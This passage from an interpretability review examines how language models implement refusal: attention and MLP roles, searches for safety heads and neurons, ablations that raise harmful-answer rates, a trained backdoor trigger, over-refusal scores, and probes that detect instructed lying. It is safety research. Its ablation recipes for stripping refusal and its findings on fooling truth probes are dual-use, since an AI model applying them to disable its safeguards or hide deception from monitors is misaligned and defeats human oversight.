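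Post-training did not systematically improve the probes for either component, so the base models could already separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Reblitz-Richardson found something similar in OLMo-3, where a probe could identify moral content with 100% accuracy at all 25 training stages examined. The directions that represent moral content had almost reached their final pretraining form before post-training began, and post-training then rotated these directions by about 40 degrees. The refusal direction had only a weak precursor in the base model.

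Refusal writing changed much more. The total harm-selective writing of the MLP layers increased in all 18 pairs, while that of attention increased in 12. In every instruct model, the MLP total was higher than the attention total. Weng and colleagues also report three summary measures:

| Measure | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| MLP writing against refusal, relative to writing towards it | 0.78 | 0.32 |
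| Attention writing against refusal, relative to writing towards it | 1.66 | 1.20 |
| MLP writing towards refusal words, relative to random words | 1.10 | 4.20 |
| Attention writing towards refusal words, relative to random words | 0.77 | 1.63 |
| Share of positive MLP writing in the final quarter of layers | 23% | 64% |

The MLP layers' contributions against refusal cancelled more than three-quarters of their contributions towards it before post-training, but only about a third afterwards. Attention still pushed slightly more against refusal than towards it, which fits with late attention opposing refusal in Sarvam-30B.

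The last row suggests that post-training moves refusal writing to the end of the network. An even spread over the layers would put about 25% of it in the final quarter, roughly the share in the base models. However, only the instruct models received their prompts in a chat template, so the formatting could cause some of the change.

Weng and colleagues tested this on six pairs, including a Gemma 4 pair that was not among the original 18. They gave both models in each pair the same plain text, ending with "Assistant response:", and took measurements at the same token.

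| Pair | Total MLP writing, base → instruct | Final-quarter share, base → instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 → 6.2 | 25% → 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.9 → 14.7 | 72% → 79% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.7 → 1.1 | 33% → 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.7 → 4.7 | 50% → 43% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.0 → 5.6 | 21% → 61% |
| Gemma-4-12B | −1.7 → 7.8 | 20% → 15% |

MLP writing increased in all six pairs, though only slightly in two, which is good evidence that post-training strengthens it. The share in the final quarter of layers rose in two pairs and fell in four. The move to the last layers seems to depend on the chat template, at least in some models. That may not matter much in practice, since people normally use instruct models with their template, but it means training alone doesn't determine where the writing happens.

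### Does the readout favour late layers?

The logit lens may exaggerate the role of late layers. It decodes the residual stream at every depth as though it were the final one, but a refusal need not be represented as output words halfway through the network. A middle layer could trigger the refusal by writing a vector that only later layers can interpret. The lens would miss that vector and attribute the refusal to whichever later layer turned it into "Sorry". MLP layers near the output also tend to write more along the directions for any given set of words, so they might score highly even if they have nothing to do with refusal.

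The comparison with random words addresses the second concern. Weng and colleagues built 16 control vocabularies of the same size as the refusal and compliance lists and repeated the measurement with each. The MLP layers in base models wrote about as strongly towards the control words as towards refusal words. After post-training, they wrote 4.2 times as strongly towards refusal words, so a general increase in the size of their updates can't explain the result.

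They also tried three other word lists on three models. One used only the word "I" for refusals, and the other two used words that the models' own refusals and answers tended to contain. The MLP layers scored higher than attention in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and list. The exception was Qwen3-8B with its longer list of refusal words, which added words such as "request" and "illegal". There, attention scored 7.73 and the MLP layers 7.16. Attention may have been raising words that describe the request, which a harmful prompt makes more likely whether or not the model refuses.

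None of these checks addresses the first concern, because they all apply the same final unembedding to the middle layers. A readout trained separately for each layer would be a better test. Kompella and Mahajan's gradient method offers some reassurance, because it placed Sarvam-30B's main write in the last expert layer without decoding the middle layers into words.

### Restoring MLP updates after altering attention

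Probes and writing scores don't show that MLP layers use the information attention provides. To test this, Weng and colleagues ran a model on a harmless prompt but replaced the attention updates in a few layers, just before the reply, with those from a matching harmful prompt. This raised the final refusal score. They then repeated the run but held a few later MLP updates at their original values, so those layers couldn't respond to the change. If the effect of attention passes through those MLP layers, much of the increase should disappear.

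With S for the final refusal score, the calculation is

total effect = S(attention changed) − S(clean)

effect removed = S(attention changed) − S(attention changed, MLP updates restored)

share removed = effect removed / total effect

The experiment covered seven combinations of model and mode (with or without reasoning), used 100 pairs of prompts for each, and also ran in the opposite direction. As a control in three models, the team restored an equal number of randomly chosen MLP layers from anywhere after the altered attention. With attention from harmful prompts placed in harmless ones, the results were:

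| Model | Attention layers changed | MLP layers restored | Share removed | Random MLP layers restored | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11–13 | 14–18 | 64% | 14, 15, 17, 22, 25 | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18–21 | 21–23 | 65% | 32, 33, 35 | 30% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 25–28 | 32–35 | 82% | 29, 32, 40, 45 | 74% |

Altering the attention also changed how often two of the models refused. Gemma-4-12B refused 14 of the 100 harmless prompts normally, 58 with the altered attention, and 16 once the MLP updates were restored. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 11, 39 and 14. The method worked poorly on Qwen3.5-9B, where restoring MLP updates removed only 19% of the effect on the score and the altered attention didn't change the number of refusals.

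Restoring any later component might weaken the effect, so Weng and colleagues compared MLP layers with attention at the same depths, using 50 pairs of prompts that they had not used to choose the layers. Restoring MLP updates removed 27% of the effect in Llama, 79% in Qwen3-8B and 83% in Gemma-4-12B. Restoring attention updates removed 19% in Gemma and increased the effect in Llama and Qwen. This is the study's strongest evidence for a route from attention to MLP layers, because it compares the two components directly.

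It's less clear that the route runs from early attention to late MLP layers. The altered attention layers were in the middle of each network. The restored MLP layers came soon after them, and none was in the final quarter. They were this early because the selection rule took the first run of MLP layers after the chosen attention layers that reliably wrote refusal, not the run that wrote it most strongly.

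The three randomly chosen control layers for Qwen3-8B were all in the final quarter of the network, and restoring them removed less than half as much of the effect as restoring layers 21 to 23. Swapping one MLP update at a time shifted the final refusal score, particularly in later layers, so the late MLP layers matter too. But much of attention's contribution seems to pass through MLP layers in the middle of the network, where the logit lens shows comparatively little writing.

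### When reasoning models write the refusal

Reasoning models produce a long chain of thought before they answer, so we can ask when refusal writing happens as well as where. In six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, Weng and colleagues could detect harmfulness throughout the reasoning, though less clearly in the middle than at either end. Total refusal writing by the MLP layers stayed low a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through, then jumped to a median of 16.76 just before the answer. Attention showed no comparable increase. With reasoning switched off, MLP writing at the same point was 13.94 and attention writing was −1.47.

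We would expect a jump like this even if the model's refusal had been determined much earlier. The score measures whether the next word is likely to be something like "Sorry". Partway through a chain of thought, the next word usually continues the reasoning, so the score would be low whether or not the model was going to refuse.

Whether a model will refuse seems to be largely settled well before the answer. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, trained probes on the activations at the first token of the reasoning in four open models. The probes predicted, with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95, whether the final answer would be a refusal. The word itself was little help in predicting this, so the information was in the activations. Some of that information may be recognition of harm, which predicts refusal without being a decision to refuse.

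Ri and colleagues also cut the reasoning short at different points and generated eight answers from each. If *q* is the share of answers that refuse, their measure of disagreement is 4q(1 − q), which is 1 for an even split and 0 when all the answers agree. After the first 20% of the reasoning, it was already below 0.2, roughly the value for a 95-to-5 split. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) likewise found that fixing the reasoning made it much easier to predict whether the model would refuse. In models trained to imitate another model's reasoning, small differences in the opening sentence could determine whether they refused.

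This may explain why the altered attention had so little effect on replies in reasoning mode. In Gemma-4-12B, it raised refusals of harmless prompts from 14 to 58 without reasoning, but only from 8 to 9 after the model had written its reasoning. By then, the reasoning was part of the model's input and had probably determined the answer.

Recognition can come earlier still, while the model is reading the request. Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026), in *What the model knows but does not say*, used a second model to translate the activations of Gemma-3-27B into plain language. For 11 of 14 medical requests that Gemma went on to refuse, the translations contained a safety concern while Gemma was still reading the request, compared with none of 20 harmless requests. Explicit refusals appeared mainly at the start of the answer. These results support a separation in time between recognising harm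 and writing a refusal, but the translations describe the whole residual stream, so they can't show whether attention or MLP layers carry out either step. The translations may also include guesses by the second model.

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that some poorly aligned reasoning models show a strong intention to refuse during their reasoning, but that this intention drops sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. The study traces the drop to attention heads that suppress refusal. It looked for the cause among heads, partly because earlier work had linked them to safety, so the result doesn't show whether MLP layers also contribute.

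### Failures of recognition and failures of writing

Refusal can go wrong at either step, and Weng and colleagues looked for signs of this in jailbreaks and over-refusals. They gave each prompt a recognition score from the probes on selected attention layers and a writing score from selected MLP layers. In the three models they plotted, jailbreaks that disguise a harmful request as an ordinary task had the lowest recognition scores and fairly low writing scores. Two other kinds of jailbreak had higher recognition scores, but their writing scores were still low. Harmless prompts that the models wrongly refused had higher recognition scores, and usually higher writing scores, than those they answered.

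They then used the scores to decide whether to add a reminder to a prompt, and whether it should stress safety, helpfulness or both. They tested eight models on prompts that included jailbreaks that had previously worked and harmless requests the models had refused. The average error rate was 30.3% with both scores, 38.1% with the recognition score alone and 35.0% with the writing score alone. Adding a safety reminder to every prompt gave an error rate of 39.5%, mostly because the models kept refusing harmless requests.

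The two scores therefore seem to carry partly different information, but some of the improvement comes from giving the classifier more numbers. When the team reduced each score to a single average, the error rate was 39.3% with both scores and 41.4% with the writing score alone. The result doesn't show that recognition is specific to attention or writing to MLP layers, because the team didn't try computing the recognition score from MLP layers and the writing score from attention.

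### Why the study of the refusal direction pointed to attention

Siu and colleagues measured how much each component contributed to the refusal direction, but only up to about the middle of the network. They covered layers 0 to 18 of 36 in Qwen3-4B and stopped even earlier in the other three models. Attention contributed most within that range, which seems to conflict with the finding that MLP layers do most of the refusal writing. However, their results could not have included an MLP layer in the final quarter of the network.

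This explanation doesn't depend on the chat template. In the six pairs that received identical text, the MLP layer that wrote most strongly in each instruct model was between 58% and 89% of the way through the network, which is past the middle even in the models where the final quarter contributed little.

The two studies also measured different things. The direction Siu and colleagues used separates harmful from harmless prompts, so it may represent recognised harm as much as a decision to refuse. If so, the large attention contributions are consistent with the probe results, since both would show attention bringing information about harm to the end of the prompt. Weng and colleagues measured support for particular output words, which is closer to measuring refusal itself.

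MLP layers may also do two different jobs. Siu and colleagues found a roughly constant push towards refusal in the first half of the network. Weng and colleagues measured harm-selective writing, which excludes that constant push, so what they measured must be a response to the request. Possibly, middle MLP layers maintain a general tendency to refuse, attention brings in information the model has extracted from the request, and MLP layers in the second half turn that information into refusal words. This would also fit the weight transplants, in which MLP weights carried over more refusal than attention weights did.

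The account combines results from different models and measures, so it is still a hypothesis. Both studies included Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2-2B, so it would be fairly easy to test by running both analyses on every layer of one of these models.

### Refusals for lack of knowledge

Models also decline to answer when they don't know something. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared these refusals with safety refusals using 213 groups of four closely matched questions. In one group, all four questions ask for a phone number. The model should decline to give a fictional character's number because there isn't one, and a private individual's because sharing it would invade their privacy. It can help with the other two, which ask for the numbers of a public library and a building's management office.

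They tested three instruct models and three versions with further training in both kinds of refusal. For each kind, they computed a refusal direction by subtracting the activations on the answerable questions. The two directions were most alike between a quarter of the way and halfway through the network, where their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79. A probe trained to detect safety refusals was 80% to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%.

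Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies why. When they decoded the Llama model's final-layer directions into words, the part shared by both kinds of refusal favoured "sorry" and "regret". The difference between the two kinds separated words such as "presently" from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". The component specific to knowledge refusals stayed near zero through most of the layers and became large only in the last few.

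They set each MLP layer's output to zero in turn to see which layers produce this component. Removing MLP layers in the last tenth of the network reduced the component more on knowledge refusals than on safety refusals. The difference was large in the Llama and Qwen models and small in Gemma. Attention also contributed. On knowledge refusals, removing the ten heads that wrote most strongly along the same direction generally had a larger effect than removing random heads.

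The experiment leaves open whether late MLP layers matter more for knowledge refusals than for safety refusals. It measured only the component specific to knowledge refusals, and safety refusals have little of that component to lose. The direction used to measure it came from the final layer, so nearby MLP layers had the most direct influence on the result. The experiment also tracked position along that direction rather than whether the model refused. Late MLP layers could be just as important for the "sorry" that both kinds of refusal share. Son and colleagues searched for attention heads that write this shared part and found them mostly in the last fifth of the network in the Llama and Qwen models, but they did not run the same search on MLP layers.

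## Rival searches for safety heads and safety neurons

Three studies looked for the parts of a model that keep it safe, and their results seem to disagree. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, found that disabling a single attention head could stop Llama 2 from refusing most harmful requests. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, found the parts responsible for safety in MLP layers. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, also found "safety neurons", but mostly in attention. The results differ partly because Zhou and colleagues scored only heads and Chen and colleagues scored only MLP neurons, so neither could have found safety components of any other kind.

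### What each search scored

Zhou and colleagues gave each head a score for each harmful prompt *q*, based on how much the model's next-token probabilities change when the head is disabled:

score(head, q) = KL( p(next token | q) ‖ p(next token | q, head disabled) )

KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and it is zero if the head makes no difference. The score counts any change, whether or not it is away from refusal. Zhou and colleagues argue that this is good enough because an aligned model's refusals all start in much the same way, so a large change probably means the model is moving towards an answer. A second version measures how far disabling a head shifts the main directions in the final layer's activations across a whole set of prompts.

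Disabling the highest-scoring head for each prompt raised the share of harmful answers from 4% to 64% in Llama-2-7b-chat and from 27% to 55% in Vicuna-7b, another model built on Llama 2. Zhou and colleagues also disabled all 1,024 heads one at a time, which is a better control for single heads than a random sample, and most had a negligible effect.

Chen and colleagues used "neuron" in the usual sense of a hidden unit in an MLP layer. They compared a model trained only to follow instructions with a version that had further safety training. Both versions processed the same text, and each neuron's score was the typical size of the difference between its two activations:

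change(n) = √ mean of [ a(n, safety-trained) − a(n, instruction-tuned) ]², over the tokens of the reply

They then copied the activations of the top neurons from the safety-trained model into the instruction-tuned model at every token as it wrote replies. With activations copied for 20,000 neurons, between 3% and 6% of the total in Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma, the model reached over 90% of the safety-trained model's score. Copying activations for the same number of random neurons, matched layer by layer, had no effect.

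The 90% figure seems to compare the two final scores directly. As a share of the gap that safety training created, the neurons recovered 102% in Llama 2, 97% in Mistral and 81% in Gemma on the main benchmark. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests from a different source, they recovered between 71% and 82%, which is still a large effect.

Zhao and colleagues defined a neuron much more broadly, as any single row or column of a weight matrix, including the matrices inside attention. One attention head in Llama 2 therefore contains about 500 of their neurons. They counted a neuron as a safety neuron if removing it changed its layer's output by more than a set threshold on every harmful prompt in a collection. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, removing safety neurons that made up about 0.5% of all neurons raised the rate of harmful answers from 4% to 87%, while removing an equal number of random neurons raised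 it to 6%. Results for Llama 3 and Mistral were similar. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, 77% of the safety neurons were in attention.

### Why the results conflict less than they seem

Zhou and colleagues found that refusal failed when they removed a component, while Chen and colleagues produced safe behaviour by adding activations. Both results could easily hold in the same model if an attention head gathers information about the request and MLP neurons use it to produce a refusal.

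The best evidence for this comes from another experiment by Zhou and colleagues, who replaced the attention weights in an aligned model with those from its base model and left everything else unchanged. The model remained nearly as safe. Safety training had evidently changed the attention weights in ways that contributed little to refusal, even though disabling a single head could still make refusal fail. The important heads probably formed during pretraining, which would also explain why many of the same heads ranked highly in both Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna.

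The same swap produced Zong and colleagues' MLP-only hybrid, which lost 39 of 100 refusals in their Qwen pair, so the trained changes to attention seem to matter more in some models than in others.

Chen and colleagues' result is weaker evidence about where safety training usually acts, because they did the training themselves with a method that only rescales the activations of MLP neurons. The attention weights in their two models were therefore identical, and copying all of the several hundred thousand MLP neurons would reproduce the safety-trained model exactly. They found that copying just 20,000 has most of the same effect, but this isn't evidence about how MLP neurons compare with heads.

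Zhou and colleagues report that three heads, with 0.018% of the model's weights, matter as much for safety as the roughly 5% that Chen and colleagues identified. But the two percentages measure different things. Chen and colleagues chose enough neurons to *create* safe behaviour in a model that lacked it, and a behaviour that takes thousands of parts to produce can fail when one of them is disabled.

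The claim that most safety neurons are in attention is harder to reconcile with the other evidence. Attention has only about a third of the weights in this model's layers, so 77% is well above chance. However, the search scored the two kinds of neuron differently. It scored MLP neurons by the size of the vector each adds to the layer's output, and attention neurons by the change in the attention weights, which are fractions that add up to one. Because the search applied one threshold to both scores, the proportion of safety neurons from each group depends on the units.

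The removal experiment took out both kinds of neuron together, so it shows that the set as a whole matters, but not that removing the 77% in attention caused most of the damage. The random control was also fairly weak. The safety neurons that mattered most were in the first 10 to 16 layers, whereas a sample drawn evenly from the whole model would consist mostly of MLP neurons spread over every layer. A stricter control would draw random neurons from the same layers and matrices as the safety neurons.

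### Disabling a head in two different ways

Even among attention heads, the result depends on how a head is disabled. Zhou and colleagues tried two methods. One made the head pay equal attention to every earlier token, so that it still wrote to the residual stream but could no longer copy selectively. The other shrank the head's output to nearly zero, which is closer to ordinary ablation.

The two methods gave very different results when the researchers chose heads for a whole set of prompts. Disabling one to five heads by equalizing their attention raised the share of harmful answers by 58 to 72 percentage points. Shrinking the output of heads instead changed the share by between −1 and +3 points. The methods also ranked mostly different heads at the top.

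Zhou and colleagues conclude that safety heads matter because they extract crucial information from the request, and that redundancy can hide the loss of a head's output. Another possibility is that a head with its attention spread evenly adds a disruptive output. It may write an average of the whole prompt where later layers normally receive something specific, and this could disrupt refusal even if the model would refuse just as well without the head. The result would then show that interfering with the head can disrupt refusal, which is a weaker claim than that refusal depends on the head.

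The comparison doesn't show which of these explanations is right, because the shrinking method may have selected the wrong heads. Shrinking the outputs of heads chosen separately for each prompt did have an effect, of up to 45 points. Testing both methods on the same heads would be more informative.

### How heads became the usual place to look

Earlier work on safety had looked at neurons and whole-layer representations. Zhou and colleagues thought it had overlooked attention, and in 2024 they presented their study as filling that gap. Later studies cited their result as a reason to start with attention heads.

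*Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, which traced a sudden loss of refusal in reasoning models to certain attention heads, explains that it focused on heads because they carry information between tokens and often specialise, and because Zhou and colleagues had already shown their importance for safety. But the study never scored an MLP layer, so it can't show that heads are a better place to look than MLP layers.

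The passage also gives a stronger reason, which is that refusal drops at a few fixed tokens that close the model's reasoning. These tokens are identical for harmful and harmless requests, so attention must bring in the information that distinguishes the two, as it does at the chat-template tokens that Weng and colleagues measured. An MLP layer at the same position could still turn that information into a loss of refusal.

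The study could easily have checked MLP layers too. It scored each head by applying a linear probe for refusal to that head's output alone, and the same calculation works for an MLP layer's output, since both are vectors added to the residual stream. The heads it found do matter, because disabling around 3% of heads brought harmful answers below 10% in poorly aligned models.

Yin and colleagues also left out MLP layers. They suggest that these layers might convert the harmful meaning of a request into refusal, and they recommend ablation experiments to test this. They say their results show that intervening on heads is sufficient, but they don't claim that heads are the only components involved.

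One of their arguments for leaving out MLP layers is unconvincing. They found similar patterns in Llama 2 and Llama 3, and reason that a badly biased method would be unlikely to produce such agreement. But omitting MLP layers from both analyses could bias both in the same direction. Their control, which replaced the selected heads with random ones, doesn't resolve this either, because it shows only that the selected heads matter more than other heads.

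Heads are still worth studying, mainly because testing them individually takes far less compute than testing neurons. Zhou and colleagues estimate that testing every head in Llama-2-7b-chat by generating full answers would take about 850 hours on one high-end GPU, while computing their score took 6 hours. If each of the model's 352,000 MLP neurons took as long to test as a head does with full generation, testing them all would take roughly 290,000 hours.

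Researchers can also separate a head's output into contributions from individual words. Yin and colleagues used this to compare heads that jailbreaks suppress with heads that stay active during a successful jailbreak. Both groups responded similarly to the words of the harmful request. They differed in their response to the text the jailbreak added around the request, which lowered one group's typical score by about 1.5 standard deviations and raised the other's by about the same amount. An MLP neuron's output can't be separated by word in this way, because the neuron receives a single vector in which information from all the words is already mixed.

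The problem is less with studying attention heads than with treating the result as an account of the whole model, since it leaves out the MLP layers. Studies that score only MLP neurons have a similar limitation because they leave out attention heads.

### Searching heads and neurons together

A search that covers both components should avoid this problem. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, give every unit in the model a switch and learn which switches to turn off. Each switch depends on an adjustable number *z*:

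m = sigmoid(z), and the unit stays on if m > 0.5

An on-off switch has no useful gradient, so the training procedure treats it as the smooth value *m* when calculating how to adjust *z*. The aim is to find a set of units whose removal stops the model from refusing but preserves its other abilities, and a penalty on the number of units keeps the set small.

Yu and colleagues ran the search on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different kinds of unit:

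| Units the search could remove | Share removed | Harmful answers | Loss on a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.8% | 0 points |
| Whole heads | 8.89% of heads | 60.2% | 10.4 points |
| Neurons | 0.32% of neurons | 96.1% | 5.5 points |
| Whole heads and MLP neurons | 3.03% of heads, 0.79% of neurons | 96.9% | 5.5 points |

The search restricted to heads removed the most weights, affected refusal the least and damaged general knowledge the most. The heads it removed contain about 120 million weights, while the neurons removed in the neuron-only search probably contain around 20 million.

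"Neuron" here includes units inside attention as well as in MLP layers, so this result is not a clear win for MLP neurons. The 0.32% could be mostly MLP units, mostly attention units or an even mixture. The table does show the advantage of small units. A search that can remove a small part of a head is far less constrained than one that must remove the whole head, along with everything else the head does.

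The row that combines heads with MLP neurons is closer to a fair comparison. That search removed similar numbers of weights from each, about 41 million from heads and 45 million from MLP neurons. But the balance depends partly on the penalties, which Yu and colleagues set at 3.0 for heads and 0.5 for neurons. The search restricted to heads also used a somewhat different training objective, and none of the searches had a random control.

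Removing heads worked much better in another test. Yu and colleagues trained a backdoor into the same model, so that it refused any request containing a particular phrase. Removing 3.61% of heads cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 6.6%, with little loss of general knowledge, and removing 0.42% of neurons cut the rate to zero. The method can therefore work on heads, and its poor result for ordinary refusal may be partly because ordinary refusal is harder to remove through whole heads than a response to a simple trigger.

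Yu and colleagues also report that a tiny circuit is enough for safety, because the model gave no harmful answers when they kept only 0.32% of its heads and 1.38% of its neurons. This is weak evidence, since a model that has lost about 99% of its components may be unable to write a coherent answer, and nonsense is scored as safe. Yu and colleagues recognise the same problem in one of their backdoor experiments, where they attribute a perfect score to the model's collapse.

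### Fifty neurons and the wording of a refusal

Some behaviours may depend on a handful of MLP neurons and others may not. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, tested this by running each prompt twice, once normally and once with a change that should affect the behaviour. For refusal, they garbled the harmful keywords. Each MLP neuron then gets a score:

importance(n) = c(n) × Δa(n)

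Δa(n) is the change in the neuron's activation between the two runs. The other factor, c(n), is how strongly the neuron's output vector favours refusal words such as "Sorry" over compliance words such as "Sure". The score is near zero if either factor is, so a high-scoring neuron must both react to the change between runs and affect these words.

In Qwen3-4B, the top 50 of 350,208 neurons were all in the last fifth of the network. Removing them reduced the model's preference for refusal words by 64% on the 16 prompts used to find them and by 57% on 200 new ones. Removing 50 random neurons from the same layers changed that preference by 0.2%.

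But the model hardly ever complied. Removing the 50 neurons changed the form of the reply to 80% of 520 harmful requests. Only 3 replies counted as harmful, all with disclaimers. Most often, the model explained that the activity was illegal and unethical instead of giving its usual "I'm unable to assist". Another 18% of replies were ambiguous, and some of these began a story or an article. Liu and colleagues conclude that the neurons control which refusal template the model uses, not whether it refuses.

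This is a reason for caution about any study that judges refusal by its opening words. A smaller test in the same paper counted 12 of 14 prompts as switching from refusal to compliance after the same 50 neurons were removed, probably because it relied more on wording. Zhao and colleagues also used keywords to identify harmful answers, so some of their 87% could be replies that no longer contained a standard refusal phrase. Weng and colleagues likewise measured a shift towards refusal words in the output of late MLP layers. Part of that shift may determine how a refusal is phrased after earlier layers have determined that the model will refuse.

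The neurons found also depend on which words the researchers choose. When Liu and colleagues replaced the refusal word in their score with a completely different one, only 30% of the top 50 neurons stayed the same. In Llama-3.1-8B, the sets found for successive words of a refusal shared only 1 to 5 neurons out of 50.

Removing the top 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B had a large effect on only two of eight behaviours, refusal and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong). In the smaller Qwen3.5-2B, the model abandoned a correct answer under pressure in 37% of 30 conversations, and removing 20 neurons reduced this to zero. But removing 10 of these neurons also stopped the model from correcting false claims in users' questions. Doubling the output of those 10 neurons raised the rate of corrections from 52% to 88%.

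Removing the top neurons had no effect on the other six behaviours, including language choice, factual recall and arithmetic. Adding a suitable direction to the residual stream in the middle layers made Qwen3-4B answer English prompts in Chinese 99% of the time. Liu and colleagues infer that attention controls such behaviours, and that small groups of MLP neurons control behaviour when safety training counters a tendency learned in pretraining.

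The second half of that claim may be right, but the experiments don't show that attention controls the rest. Liu and colleagues never removed an attention head. They tested at most 200 neurons, or 0.06% of the total, and a behaviour spread over thousands of MLP neurons would survive their removal just as well as one in attention. For example, removing 200 neurons changed at most one answer in 16 on factual recall, yet causal tracing gives good evidence that MLP layers do much of the recall. The score used to select neurons counts only their direct effect on output words, so it picked neurons in the last two layers, whereas the strongest effects in causal tracing are usually much earlier.

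Results also varied by model. Removing the top 50 neurons reduced the preference for refusal words by about 60% in Qwen3-4B, by 39% in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, and not at all in Gemma-2-9B. The search may have missed the relevant neurons in Gemma-2-9B, since Liu and colleagues warn that their standard score picks out the wrong neurons in models that normalise each layer's output, as Gemma does. Nguyen and colleagues found that whole MLP layers did affect refusal in that model. The choice of score also matters. In Llama-3.1-8B, ranking the same candidate neurons by a gradient-based score gave a 43% reduction, compared with 30% for perturbation probing.

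Liu and colleagues also compared the weights of the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5-7B. Every change above a certain size was in attention, and none was in their 50 neurons. They suggest that training adjusted attention to send safety signals through MLP neurons that already existed.

The weight swaps suggest the reverse, that trained MLP weights use heads that already existed. The swaps are the stronger evidence because they measure behaviour. A cut-off on the size of individual changes would miss many small ones, and MLP layers have far more weights to spread them across. But nobody has swapped the weights of this pair, and each account could be true of different models.

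### What a fair comparison would need

To compare attention heads with MLP neurons fairly, researchers would have to use sets of equal size. If size is measured by number of weights, a set of eight heads in Llama-3.1-8B should be compared with a set of about 850 neurons. A study could also reasonably match the two sets by how much they normally add to the residual stream, and a result that held under both measures would be much more convincing.

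The safety heads and the safety neurons would each need random controls of the same unit type, drawn from the same layers and with similar activity. Both sets would also need testing on new prompts, because there are far more neurons than heads to choose from, and the best few from a larger pool will look better by luck alone. The removal method should be the same for both, and someone should read the answers in full instead of checking for "Sorry".

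The most useful addition would be to remove the two sets separately and then together. Suppose a model refuses 100 harmful requests, and still refuses 40 without the heads and 40 without the neurons. If the two sets are successive steps in one mechanism, removing both should still leave about 40 refusals, because removing either set already disables the mechanism. If they act independently, about 16 (40% of 40) should remain. If each set can compensate for the loss of the other, then unlike in this example, removing either one alone would have little effect, while removing both would stop most refusals.

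SafeSeek's combined search found a set of attention heads and a similarly sized set of MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Yu and colleagues report only the effect of removing both sets together, so removing each set alone would be an easy first experiment.

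## Instructed lying and deception probes

A model that lies must have access to the right answer but give a different one. In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) looked for where this switch happens in LLaMA-2-70b-chat, which has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each. They asked the model whether simple statements about cities, animals and other topics were true. To rule out honest mistakes, they used only statements that a much smaller Llama model had judged correctly and confidently.

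The model could judge over 95% of statements correctly with honest prompts, but often less than 5% with the best lying prompts. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model could only score this low by working out the truth and then giving the opposite answer. Getting it to lie this consistently took careful prompting. The researchers had to write the start of its reply, because it otherwise tended to begin with "False" whether or not the statement was true.

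### Patching attention from an honest run into a lying one

Campbell and colleagues ran the model on each statement with an honest prompt and again with a lying prompt. They then copied attention outputs from the honest run into the lying run, five adjacent layers at a time, at the last 25 tokens. Copying the outputs from layers 19 to 23 had the largest effect, raising accuracy under the lying prompt from 2% to 63%.

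To find which heads mattered, the researchers left one head at a time out of the patch. Of the 320 heads in these layers, only 46 lowered accuracy when left out. Patching just those 46, or 0.9% of the model's heads, raised accuracy to 83%. This was better than patching all 320, so some of the other heads probably pushed the model away from the honest answer.

An accuracy of 63% is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a patch that only scrambled the instruction to lie and left the model guessing would raise accuracy from 2% to 50%. The 83% is more convincing. With a different lying prompt, patching the same 46 heads raised accuracy to 98%, almost matching the honest run. With the original prompt, however, patching them raised accuracy on statements about inventions only from 20% to 40%, which is still worse than guessing.

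The researchers patched only attention outputs, so the experiment can't show whether patching MLP outputs would have worked as well. They also found that attention layers before layer 40 added almost nothing directly to the scores of "True" and "False". This suggests that the heads in layers 19 to 23 affect the answer through later components, which could be other heads, MLP layers or both.

It's also unclear what the 46 heads transferred. The honest run contains an instruction to be honest, but by the middle layers it may also contain the answer the model is about to give. Copying either into the lying run could make the model answer correctly. Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the signal represents truth, intent or the answer.

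### What a flipped truth probe means

Campbell and colleagues also trained linear probes on each head's output at the last token to tell true statements from false ones. They trained the probes on honest runs and tested them on lying runs. Some probes in the early and middle layers remained about 90% accurate, but after about layer 23, accuracy fell as low as 10% for many probes. Probes trained separately on honest and lying runs also had weights pointing in opposite directions after this layer. The researchers suggest that the model estimates whether the statement is true, then reverses this estimate around layers 19 to 23.

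A simpler explanation for the flip is that a probe trained on honest runs could be detecting the model's upcoming answer instead of the truth. In those runs, the model answers "True" to every true statement, so the two match. In a lying run, the model answers "False" to the same statements, and the probe would get nearly all of them wrong. The residual stream might still represent the truth along some other direction.

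*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) makes this problem precise for questions with two possible answers. If a probe's training examples all come from prompts that call for the true answer, its labels can't distinguish truth from the answer the prompt calls for. On deceptive prompts, those two labels are opposites, so the same probe's two scores must satisfy

AUC(truth) + AUC(prescribed answer) = 1

When the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the truth, a probe with an AUC of 0.374 for detecting truth has an AUC of 0.626 for detecting the prescribed answer. Studies have reported truth-probe scores about this low, both for models told to deceive and for models after reinforcement learning. A score below 0.5 doesn't show that the model has lost track of the truth. In one comparison, two probes were both perfect on new examples from honest contexts, but they scored 0.080 and 0.986 when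 tested on a shared set of examples where truth and the prescribed answer conflicted.

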